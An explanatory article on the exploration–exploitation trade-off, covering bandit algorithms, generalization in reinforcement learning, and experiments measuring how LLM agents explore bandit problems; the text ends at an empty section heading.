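# Exploration and exploitation in LLM agents placed in unfamiliar environments

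## The choice between exploring and exploiting

When an agent does not fully know its surroundings, it can use its next action to explore or to exploit. Exploring means choosing an action for the information it brings, even if another action looks better now. Exploiting means choosing the action that looks best given what the agent already knows. For example, a diner exploits by ordering the usual dish and explores by ordering an unfamiliar one, which may make tonight's meal worse but help the diner choose better meals later. A single action rarely serves both purposes well, so an agent has to divide its actions between them to do well over time.

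William Thompson published a method for balancing exploration and exploitation in 1933, with clinical trials in mind. Doctors can only find the better of two drugs by trying both, which means giving some patients the worse one. The same problem now arises for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them as agents. An LLM agent repeatedly reads observations and chooses actions in an environment, such as a website, a company's software or a video game. The model has often not been trained on that particular environment, so it has to find out what it needs to know by acting.

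### Bandits and regret

The simplest setting for studying the trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay out at different rates, and can learn the rates only by playing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the basic version. An agent has a fixed set of options, called arms, and a fixed number of rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's distribution. The distributions never change, and the agent does not know them. For example, a news site might pick a headline for each new visitor, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, or a doctor might pick a treatment for each new patient.

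The agent sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Researchers call this restriction bandit feedback, and it makes exploration necessary. For example, a doctor who gives a patient one of two drugs never finds out how the same patient would have fared on the other. By contrast, someone who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did, so they don't need to buy a stock to learn about it.

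Regret measures an agent's performance by the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. If the best arm pays 0.8 on average, and the agent spends 30 of its 100 rounds on an arm that pays 0.6 and the rest on the best arm, its regret is 30 × 0.2 = 6. This calculation requires the true averages, which the researcher who built the bandit knows but the agent doesn't. Theorists mostly care about how regret grows. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds (linear regret), the agent loses as much per round late in the run as early on. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

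### Four strategies, one decision

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms, A and B, in each round, and each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. In the first 12 rounds, the agent chose A ten times and received a 1 six times, and it chose B twice and received a 1 once. The agent now has to choose an arm for round 13.

The greedy strategy always chooses the arm with the best average so far. A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.50, so it picks A. It ignores that B's average comes from only two trials.

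Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise acts greedily. With epsilon at 0.1, it would pick A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05. The random picks never stop, however, so if the arms' average rewards differ by 0.2, this agent loses 0.01 per round on average for as long as it plays. Its regret therefore grows linearly, as Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. They prove that shrinking epsilon over time on a suitable schedule keeps regret low, but the schedule depends on a lower bound for the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, which an agent in a new environment would not normally have. In their experiments, a well-tuned version of this strategy did best in almost every case, but performance deteriorated quickly when the tuning was poor.

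UCB, short for upper confidence bound, chooses by a formula that rewards ignorance. In UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues introduced, each arm gets the index

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds played so far, n is the number of those rounds spent on that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. (Textbooks vary in the details; Slivkins puts the total number of rounds where this formula has t.) The agent plays the arm with the highest index. For A that is 0.60 + √(2 ln 12 / 10), about 1.305. For B it is 0.50 + √(2 ln 12 / 2), about 2.076. UCB1 picks B by a wide margin.

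It does not stay with B regardless. The table follows the calculation on the assumption that B now fails every time.

| Rounds played | A's record | A's index | B's record | B's index | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 of 10 | 1.305 | 1 of 2 | 2.076 | B |
| 13 | 6 of 10 | 1.316 | 1 of 3 | 1.641 | B |
| 14 | 6 of 10 | 1.327 | 1 of 4 | 1.399 | B |
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 1.336 | 1 of 5 | 1.241 | A |

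After three failures with B, the agent returns to A. B's index then rises again, because t grows while B's n stays the same, and the agent eventually retries B. UCB1 is optimistic in that it treats each arm as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. An arm can have a high index because its average reward is high or because the agent has rarely tried it, and either is a reason to play it.

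Auer and colleagues prove that, with this bonus, the expected regret of UCB1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Lai and Robbins had already shown that, under mild assumptions, no strategy can achieve slower growth. For two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.2, UCB1's upper bound is about 370 after 10,000 rounds, compared with an expected regret of 2,000 for an agent that always played the worse arm.

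Thompson sampling gets a similar effect through random sampling. For each arm, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the arm's true payout rate and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. To choose, it draws one rate from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the higher draw. If the agent began by treating all rates as equally likely, then after the 12 rounds its distribution for A is fairly narrow and centered near 0.6, while its distribution for B is spread widely around 0.5. B's draw is higher about 38% of the time, so Thompson sampling picks B with that probability, which is also the probability, given the record, that B is the better arm.

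An example in Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, shows the differences between the strategies more clearly. Two arms have been tried a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes. A third has been tried five times, with two successes. The greedy strategy plays the first arm and will probably never return to the third. Epsilon-greedy divides its random trials equally between the second and third arms, though the second has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling plays the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

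### How greedy gets stuck

Picking A in round 13 is reasonable in itself, but always picking the option with the higher observed average can be a mistake. Suppose B's true average reward is 0.8 and A's is 0.6. A greedy agent keeps playing A, whose observed average stays somewhere near 0.6. B's observed average stays at exactly 0.50 because only playing B could change it, so the agent never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake.

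Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a simple example of a greedy algorithm getting stuck on the worse option. Option 1 always pays ½. Option 2 pays 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing, so it pays ¼ more per round on average. The algorithm tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average payoff so far. With probability ¼, the trial of option 2 pays nothing, which leaves its average at 0. Option 1's average stays at ½, so the algorithm never picks option 2 again. Over 1,000 rounds, such a run earns about 250 less than always picking option 2 would on average, and the expected loss grows with more rounds.

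Good luck can also lock an agent into a poor arm. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms that give a reward with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst arm gives a reward on its first two trials, the agent's estimate for it rises well above the 0.5 it assumes for untried arms. Further play moves the estimate toward the true rate of 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent keeps choosing that arm. Trying every arm more times at the start makes this lock-in rarer, but Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, note that it can happen after any number of initial trials.

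Foster and Rakhlin attribute the greedy algorithm's failure to missing feedback. If the agent saw the reward of every option in every round, the greedy algorithm would do well, because its estimate for the neglected option would keep improving even when the agent didn't choose it.

### When actions change what comes next

A bandit offers the same arms in every round, whatever the agent did in the last one. In most environments, an agent's actions change what it can see or do next. An agent that walks through a door sees a different room, and one that burns its only rope cannot climb down later. The standard model of such environments is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, and the odds of each possible reward and next state depend only on the current state and that action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking its next action based on what it has seen. Reinforcement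 learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error on a reward signal.

Exploration takes more steps when the environment has multiple states than it does in a bandit problem. A bandit agent can try an untested arm in one round, but an agent that wants to try an untested action in a distant room first has to get there, perhaps through a long run of steps that earn no reward.

Partial observability and sparse rewards make the choice even harder. Under partial observability, the agent sees only part of the state. The player of a text adventure, for example, reads a description of one room but can't see what is in the closed chest or how the rooms beyond are laid out. Two situations can then look identical but call for different actions, so the agent has to remember what it has already tried. Some actions, such as opening the chest, may be worth taking purely for what they reveal. When rewards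 are sparse, hardly any action earns one. In a game that rewards only finishing a level, a beginner scores zero for many steps, and a strategy that compares average rewards can't tell which actions are better.

The "combination lock", a classical example that Foster and Rakhlin use, shows why epsilon-greedy, which is merely wasteful on bandits, is hopeless on some other problems. The agent has to pass through a chain of positions with two actions at each. One action moves it forward and the other ends the attempt, and the agent gets a reward only at the end of the chain. An agent that acts at random gets through 10 positions about once in a thousand attempts and 20 positions about once in a million, since every extra position halves its chances. But an agent that records which action ended the attempt at each position, and never repeats that action there, fails at most 20 times on a chain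 of 20.

### Random and directed exploration

The two agents at the lock explore in different ways. Random (or "undirected") exploration picks actions by chance, ignoring the agent's past experience. Directed exploration uses that experience to decide what to try. The distinction goes back to work by Sebastian Thrun in 1992, and according to *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), directed methods usually do better. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that as the number of states grows, the amount of exploration needed generally rises exponentially with random methods but can rise only polynomially with directed ones.

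Epsilon-greedy uses random exploration, and UCB1 uses directed exploration. Thompson sampling is also directed, even though it draws random numbers, because the spread of its draws for each arm depends on how much the agent knows about that arm.

In environments with states, the simplest directed method is to count visits. The designer adds a bonus to the environment's reward, and the bonus shrinks the more often the agent has visited a state. This gives the agent something to pursue even where the environment gives no reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) cites an earlier bonus of one over the square root of the number of visits, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. In a large environment, however, the agent may never meet exactly the same state twice, and then every count is at most one. A plain count also covers only one step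 ahead. A corridor that the agent has walked a hundred times brings almost no bonus, even if it is the only way to a door that the agent has never opened. *DORA The Explorer* (2018) therefore argues that the exploratory value of an action should include what the agent could learn further along the path.

The importance of deliberate exploration outside constructed examples is less settled than the theory suggests. Some early successes of RL with neural networks relied on little more than random exploration. Foster and Rakhlin, who study the theory of deliberate exploration, write that its practical importance remains unclear, including in systems built on large pre-trained models. A model trained on a lot of text about doors and chests may not need to try every action in every room, but it may also rely on that training when it should check what is in the room.

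### A language model as the agent

An LLM produces text. A program called the harness turns it into an agent by feeding it observations, keeping its memory and carrying out its actions. The harness puts a description of the task, the history so far and the latest observation into the prompt, the text that the model reads. The model writes its reasoning, if the harness allows it, and then names an action. The harness carries out that action in the environment and adds the action and its result to the history. The cycle then repeats with a longer prompt.

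Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran this loop on bandit problems and found that most of the 2023 models and prompts they tried did not explore reliably. In one version, the prompt described five buttons, stated how many rounds there would be, and listed the earlier presses with their rewards. The model answered with the next button to press, so a run of 100 rounds took 100 calls to the model. Variations of the prompt included giving the history as a raw list or as a summary with the number of presses and average reward for each button, and having the model answer at once or reason in writing first.

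An LLM agent explores only if the text it generates happens to name an action it knows little about. UCB1's formula forces it to explore, but nothing in the LLM agent's loop computes a bonus or draws from a probability distribution over payout rates. Some of the agent's exploration can come from chance. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at temperature 1 the same prompt can lead to different buttons. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran many of their tests at temperature 0, which removes this randomness, so any remaining exploration had to come from how the model used the history. They also caution that randomness in the words doesn't necessarily produce randomness in the choice of button.

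The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while the loop runs, so the agent can learn about its environment only from the prompt. This is called in-context learning. If the harness drops information from the history, the agent can no longer use it.

### What "without task-specific training" means

An LLM, unlike a textbook bandit algorithm, starts with what it learned in training. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) divides this training into two stages. In pre-training, the model acquires language and general knowledge by learning to predict text from very large collections. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and act in line with human preferences, often using RL in which people's judgements of its answers supply the reward. Many developers now add RL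 on mathematics, programming and computer use.

An agent can go through all of this, and also learn in context, and still count as an agent without task-specific training. The label excludes only agents trained on the environment or task in which they are tested. A model that has had RL on programming problems and then meets a puzzle game for the first time qualifies, but a model trained on thousands of rounds of that game does not. A conventional RL agent usually doesn't qualify either, because it learns by changing its weights in the same environment where researchers measure it.

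Before LLMs were common as agents, several groups trained transformers, the type of neural network used in LLMs, on recordings of RL agents or experts at work. The trained networks explored in context on related tasks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues observe that these results leave open whether a general-purpose LLM, trained in the usual way, would do the same.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. Pre-training text includes textbooks on bandit algorithms and walkthroughs of well-known games, so a model can know a good deal about an environment without having acted in it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues presented some of their bandits as a job of choosing advertisements, partly in the hope that this would call up the model's knowledge of bandit algorithms. A game that its makers have kept private is more likely to be unfamiliar. Help in the prompt is another unclear case. A hint to balance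 exploration against exploitation, or a table of averages that the harness has computed, does not count as training because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it does part of the agent's work.

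## Why a new environment demands exploration

Researchers often train an RL agent on a limited set of environments and then test whether it generalizes, meaning whether it does well in similar environments it has never seen. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that this depends on how the agent behaves on arrival as well as on what it learned in training. Limited training leaves the agent unsure which of many possible environments it is in, so it does best if it tests its guesses and tries something else when they fail.

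### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to get out of buildings that each have two doors in the lobby, one leading outside and the other into a closet. In 60% of buildings, the exit is behind the left door. A policy that always tries the left door gets out on the first try in those buildings and never gets out of the other 40%. A policy that tries the left door and, if that fails, the right door always gets out, taking 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 tries on average.

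An RL agent can easily learn to keep opening the same wrong door, which no sensible person would do. Suppose it trained in 50 buildings whose lobbies all look different. It can memorize which door is right for each lobby. After that, it opens no more wrong doors in training, so training no longer teaches it what to do after opening one. In a new building, it still chooses a door by how the lobby looks, but the choice is now a guess. If the guess is wrong, the agent returns to a lobby that looks the same as before and chooses the same door again.

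The better policy requires memory, because the agent has to know that it has already tried the left door. An agent without memory would have to choose at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that such an agent does best when it picks each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here, it would pick left 55% of the time and need 1.98 tries on average.

### Averaging over the environments still possible

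According to Ghosh and colleagues, a new environment works like a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) even when the agent can see everything in it, because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. They call this an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes only from the agent's lack of knowledge.

The setup starts with all the environments that the agent might face and a probability for each. Training rules some of them out and makes others more likely. A test then works as if someone drew one environment according to the updated probabilities and put the agent in it without saying which. The value of a policy is its expected return (total reward), averaged over the environments that are still possible:

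J(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π)

Here π is the policy, M is an environment, D is what the agent saw in training, and J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in M. The sum runs over all environments. If the initial probabilities are right, J(π) equals the expected return at test time. In the door example, suppose the agent loses 1 point each time it tries a wrong door and has at most 20 tries. Always trying left has a value of −0.4 × 20 = −8, and trying left and then right has a value of −0.4.

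*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) describes the epistemic POMDP as an instance of the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model that predates its use for generalization. In that model, the agent's beliefs are effectively part of the state, so an action can be worth taking because it improves those beliefs. The objective needs no separate exploration bonus like the one in UCB1.

For example, suppose the lobby also has a floor plan that takes one step to read, and that a wrong door now wastes 10 steps because it opens onto a long corridor. Going straight for the left door wastes 0.4 × 10 = 4 steps on average, while reading the plan takes 1. A policy that maximizes J therefore reads the plan. Reading the plan is exploration in the strict sense, whereas a greedy agent would try the left door first anyway.

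Reading the plan also wastes time in each individual building, because an agent that knew the building would walk straight to the exit. Training that seeks the best policy for known buildings will therefore teach the agent not to read the plan. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can follow a map, which always works if the robot reads it correctly, or peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps. In new zoos, peeking works better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps.

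### Experiments with exploration at test time

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument with a guessing game based on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The agent sees a picture and picks one of ten labels. A correct label ends the episode, while a wrong one loses the agent 1 point and it guesses again on the same picture, for up to 20 steps. The researchers trained a standard RL algorithm, DQN, on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, the agent either got the label right immediately or repeated the same wrong label until the steps ran out. Poor exploration in training can't explain this, because the training data included every label for every picture. Two variants did equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first failure, and the other tried labels in order from most to least likely, which is the best possible policy for this game.

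LEEP, an agent built for harder problems, approximates the averaged objective. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalizes disagreement between them, and combines them so that any action favored by at least one can still be chosen. It was tested on four games from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP outscored PPO, another standard RL algorithm, on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's policy ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, while LEEP's did not.

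LEEP's policies have no memory, however. When they disagree, the agent acts more randomly, which may get it out of a mistake but is a poor way to search a maze. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random actions with a policy that has memory and is trained to visit as many different states as possible. The paper's agent, ExpGen, also has ten policies trained to earn reward. When enough of them agree, ExpGen takes the action they chose. Otherwise, it explores for a few steps. It solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP and 56% for PPO. On Heist, where the player has to find keys, the figures were 74%, 45% and 24%.

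This is the best evidence here that deliberate exploration at test time helps, since ExpGen and LEEP differ mainly in how they act when unsure. But the gains were confined to a few games. ExpGen scored the same as PPO on FruitBot and somewhat lower than PPO on Plunder. On Plunder, a method that trains agents to ignore irrelevant features scored about four times as high as ExpGen. The agent's main difficulty in such games may be recognizing what it sees, and exploring does little to help with that.

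### Experiments with exploration during training

Exploration can also help an agent generalize by giving it broader experience before the test. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) demonstrate this on a 5 × 5 grid in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In training, the agent always started in the same corner and had to reach an adjacent corner. At test time, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. One agent explored with epsilon-greedy and the other with a version of UCB, and each had 100 runs of 1,000 episodes. Both quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the UCB agent still reliably took the best route, while the epsilon-greedy agent did much worse and varied widely between runs. The epsilon-greedy agent had rarely visited the squares it now needed to cross.

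The same authors then built EDE, which steers training toward states where the agent's estimates are most uncertain. On new Procgen levels, its median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. On Crafter, a game that generates a new world for every episode, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the base agent alone. These agents explored during training, so the results don't show whether an agent should test its guesses after it enters a new environment.

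More exploration in training can make an agent generalize worse. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 layouts of a four-room grid and tested them on 200 layouts that they could not have encountered in training. One agent explored throughout training, while another explored only at the start of each episode and then learned to reach the goal from wherever it had ended up. The first agent covered more of the environment but generalized worse. Its estimates of how much reward to expect from each state were also less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues think this explains the worse generalization, though they note that their experiments don't fully isolate the effect.

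### When exploring is not worth the price

Reading the floor plan takes one step and saves, on average, the chance of a wrong guess times the steps that a wrong guess wastes. If the left door were right in 99% of buildings, reading the plan would save only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 steps, so the agent should just go left. In general, an agent whose prior beliefs are already right has little to gain from checking them. Ghosh and colleagues note that if a single policy is best in every environment still possible, the agent can simply follow it. But they also prove that a policy that is best in 99% of the possible environments can do worse than acting at random if it performs badly enough in the remaining 1%.

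Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, measured what an agent gains and loses by exploring. They trained agents on recorded data from a two-armed bandit in which one arm gave a reward half the time and the other had never been tried. Such training usually penalizes uncertain actions, and with a large enough penalty the agent always played the known arm. An agent trained to do well on average across possible environments briefly tried the unknown arm and then settled on the better one. Over 100 rounds, it did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the unknown arm was worse and clearly better when that arm was better. Across 33 larger benchmark datasets, this method was about level with the leading cautious ones. It did best where the recorded behavior was poor, or was middling and covered a moderate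 range of situations, which makes sense because good recordings leave less to discover.

A short horizon also makes exploration less worthwhile. In a proof by Ghosh and colleagues, an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or try one of two switches. One switch gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Trying a switch has an expected reward of −0.5, so an agent with a single step should stay put. But if the agent can see and remember the result, it will know which switch is better and can get 1 on every later step. With just two steps, trying a switch has an expected total reward of 0.5, which is better than staying put.

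Rentschler and Roberts (2025) varied the horizon in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They used RL to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on three-armed bandits whose payout rates stayed fixed for a random number of episodes and then changed. In the table, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means always choosing the best arm.

| Average episodes before rates change | Fine-tuned Llama | Thompson sampling |
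|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

When the rates changed after about one episode, neither agent did measurably better than chance, because what they learned was out of date before they could use it.

Too little exploration can be worse than none. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let one LLM agent explore a simulated household and passed its findings to a second agent that had to carry out a task there. When the explorer had only 10 steps, the second agent succeeded less often than it did with no findings. Ye and colleagues attribute this to incomplete information acting as noise.

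Irreversible actions make learning by trial and error a poor strategy. If the closet door locks behind the agent, the agent can no longer try left and then right, and it gets out in only 60% of buildings. Reading the floor plan first becomes more valuable, but an agent that has no safe way to look first may do best to avoid the risky action. Zisselman and colleagues warn that agents should restrict their exploration at test time where a wrong action can lead to disaster. They suggest using a group of learned estimates to rule out unsafe actions, but this only works if training has taught the agent what is unsafe.

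### How far the argument applies to language models

The averaged objective defines the best policy for any agent that is unsure about its environment, including an LLM agent. An LLM agent's harness normally adds each failed attempt to the prompt, so the model, unlike the DQN agent in the clothing game, doesn't get the same input twice and can rule out what it has already tried.

Memory alone is not enough, though. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes while hiding the walls and the goal from view. It solved 85% of the training mazes, which it could do by bumping into walls to work out which maze it was in. In new mazes, it did about as well as a random policy, because it could test its guesses about which maze it was in but none of them was right. An LLM's pre-training covers far more situations, so its guesses are more likely to include one close to the truth.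 But nobody has written down the probabilities that an LLM implicitly assigns to different environments, and J(π) is guaranteed to match test performance only if those probabilities are right. They are most likely to be wrong where designers have deliberately broken with convention, as in altered versions of the text-based household world ALFWorld or the games without instructions in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

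It is also unclear whether ordinary training pushes an LLM toward the best policy. Pre-training rewards predicting text, and *Beyond Markovian* (2025) points out that conventional RL confines exploration to the training phase, so the model may not reconsider its approach at test time. The paper proposes BARL, which trains an LLM on the Bayes-adaptive objective and outperformed conventional RL on synthetic and mathematical reasoning tasks. Even the right objective may not be enough. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) found that when exploring means giving up early reward, leading methods for training agents to adapt across episodes get stuck in policies that don't explore at all.

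The fine-tuned Llama model learned to explore without any exploration bonus, but it needed enough memory. On Frozen Lake, a grid world with hidden holes, it scored 0.67 when it could see the last 1,024 tokens (units of text) of its history and 0.12 when it could see only 256. Rentschler and Roberts had expected that training would also have to credit the model for rewards in later episodes, when exploration becomes useful. Removing this credit lowered the Frozen Lake score to 0.41 but made no appreciable difference on bandits, where the model still began with varied choices and narrowed them as it gathered evidence. They liken this to Thompson sampling. However, their model was trained on the same kinds of task that they tested it on, while a general-purpose LLM has to rely on whatever behavior its training happened to produce.

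## How language models behave on bandit problems

Bandit problems are the simplest way to test whether a general-purpose LLM explores. The researcher knows the true payout rates and can compare the model's choices with those of UCB and Thompson sampling, which explore well. Krishnamurthy and colleagues published the best-known early test in 2024. Its scores are out of date because its models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2) date from 2023, but later studies still use its measures of failure.

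### Five buttons and 32 prompts

The main problem had five buttons. The best one paid out with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. An easier version had four buttons and a gap of 0.5. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, and a few lasted 200 or 500.

The 32 prompt designs combined five two-way choices. The prompt described the arms as buttons or advertisements, included or left out a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, and gave either the full list of past rounds or a summary. The model either chose a single arm or gave a probability for each arm so that a program could draw one, and it either answered immediately or reasoned in writing first (chain of thought). The basic prompt used buttons, no hint, the full list of rounds, a single arm and no reasoning.

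Each variation tested a guess about what might be limiting the model's performance. For example, asking for probabilities would help a model that can work out the right probabilities but can't reliably sample from them. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much to run as GPT-3.5, so the researchers tested it on the main problem in only ten configurations, with ten runs of each.

### Counting failures instead of rewards

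Ten runs of 100 rounds are too few to compare agents by reward. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB, even though it abandoned the best button in half of its runs. In the other runs, it happened to settle on the best button early and then earned more than UCB, which kept trying the other buttons. More rounds would reveal the difference, but each round requires a call to the model.

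Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for signs that an agent would keep failing however long it played. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the agent never picks the best arm from that round to the end, and SuffFailFreq(t) is the share of runs in which this happens. The researchers usually set t at the halfway point. More rounds are unlikely to help in such a run, because an agent that doesn't play the best arm gets no new evidence that the arm is good.

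An agent can also fail by continuing to play all arms about equally, making little use of what it has seen. The researchers call this a uniform-like failure and detect it with MinFrac, the share of rounds that the agent spends on its least-played arm, averaged over runs. MinFrac multiplied by the number of arms ranges from 0, when the agent ignores at least one arm completely, to 1, when it plays all arms equally. This value falls as a good agent learns which arms are poor, but stays high in a uniform-like failure.

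The greedy algorithm, which does not deliberately explore, has suffix failures in nearly half of all runs. It tries each of the five buttons once, then always presses the one with the highest average payout so far. The best button pays nothing on its first trial with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four pays on its first trial with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. Both happen in about 35% of runs, and greedy then never returns to the best button. The remaining failures come from bad luck later in the run.

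The table shows results for the main problem after 100 rounds. A reward of 1 means always playing the best button, and 0 means never playing it.

| Agent | Runs | Median reward | Suffix failures from round 50 | MinFrac × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 1,000 | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
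| GPT-4, basic prompt with hint | 10 | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt asking for probabilities | 10 | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and repeated request to reason | 10 | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button about as often as the greedy algorithm did. In 20 longer runs of 500 rounds each, more than 60% ended in suffix failures, and the average reward fell well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling. Asking for probabilities eliminated suffix failures but produced uniform-like failures. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse still.

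GPT-4 had some trouble exploiting as well as exploring, so it was not simply greedy. With the basic prompt, it picked the button with the best average in only 52% of rounds, compared with 76% for UCB. It tended to stay with one button for several rounds at a time, and often that button didn't have the best average.

On the easier problem, most GPT-4 configurations avoided suffix failures and earned high rewards while behaving much like the greedy algorithm. When one option is far better than the rest, a few trials usually reveal it, so success on an easy bandit is weak evidence that a model can explore.

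### The prompt that worked

Only one configuration avoided both kinds of failure on the main problem. It used GPT-4 at temperature 0, with the hint to explore, the summary of each button's record and a request for written reasoning. The request had to appear twice, because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when only the opening instructions asked for it. Without the second request, three runs in ten had suffix failures, though with so few runs that difference could be due to chance.

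A larger check used 40 runs of 200 rounds for each prompt. The successful prompt had suffix failures in one run (3%), and the same prompt with a full list of rounds instead of the summary had them in five (12%). The first prompt counts as successful because it kept exploring and gradually converged on the best button, as Thompson sampling does. Its median reward was still only 0.54, compared with 0.60 for greedy, which doesn't explore, and 0.70 for UCB.

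Krishnamurthy and colleagues cautiously concluded that a model of that generation could explore if given the right prompt, but that the prompt supplied part of the solution. Two numbers per button are enough to summarize a bandit, but in an environment where the agent rarely meets the same situation twice, nobody can give it a table of averages, and deciding what to put in a summary is itself a hard problem.

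### Testing exploitation and exploration separately

An agent that ends up on the wrong arm may have explored too little or misread its own results. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) examines exploration and exploitation separately, and a later version of the paper adds models from the GPT-5 family.

In a test of exploitation, each model received a finished history with the same number of trials for each of five buttons and had to name the button with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and they got worse as the history grew longer or the top two averages moved closer together. GPT-5-mini answered every question correctly. GPT-4 couldn't reliably find the best button in a raw list of rounds, which partly explains why it benefited from a summary in the earlier results.

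However, an agent can exploit well and still explore too little. The greedy algorithm always plays the option with the highest average reward so far, and it has suffix failures in almost half of its runs on the five-button problem. GPT-5-mini's perfect score rules out poor exploitation as a cause of failure, but whether the model explores enough remains untested.

Exploitation is also harder outside plain bandits. In a contextual bandit, the best arm depends on information the agent sees before each choice, such as a visitor's age and location. Harris and Slivkins showed the models two numbers on a screen and two buttons whose average rewards depended linearly on those numbers. GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size. GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 when it could write and run Python code, but that experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and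 under five minutes without code.

Linear regression, a standard statistical method, did well on that problem because the rewards were linear. Harris and Slivkins then wrote a version in words, where the context was a set of items in a room and the actions included eating the food or leaving. The rewards in this version were not linear, and linear regression found the best action only about 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still did worse, with or without the researchers' aids. However, the GPT-5 models had no code tool in these tests, so the comparison doesn't cover a recent model that can run the regression itself.

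The models were more useful when there were too many options to try. In one task, the arms were 1,682 movies and the rewards came from one user's ratings. The LLM proposed a short list, and UCB1 then chose among the movies on it for 1,000 rounds. With lists of ten, the total reward averaged 735 for Mistral-7B and 672 for Qwen-2.5, compared with 570 for ten random movies. With lists of 19, both models scored between 675 and 680, while a list with one random movie from each genre scored 617.

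The advantage carried over to a task where the agent had to find a research paper's title from its abstract. The reward was the similarity between the proposed title and the real one. For papers in experimental high-energy physics, five titles from GPT-4o averaged 0.83, while five real titles of related papers averaged 0.52. The papers were newer than GPT-4o's training data, so it couldn't have memorized the answers.

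UCB1 did the exploring here, in the sense of choosing actions for the information they bring. The LLM made its proposals before seeing any reward, so it only narrowed the options to plausible ones, which is valuable when the good options look good in advance. Harris and Slivkins describe this as using an LLM to explore.

### Choosing which peer to ask

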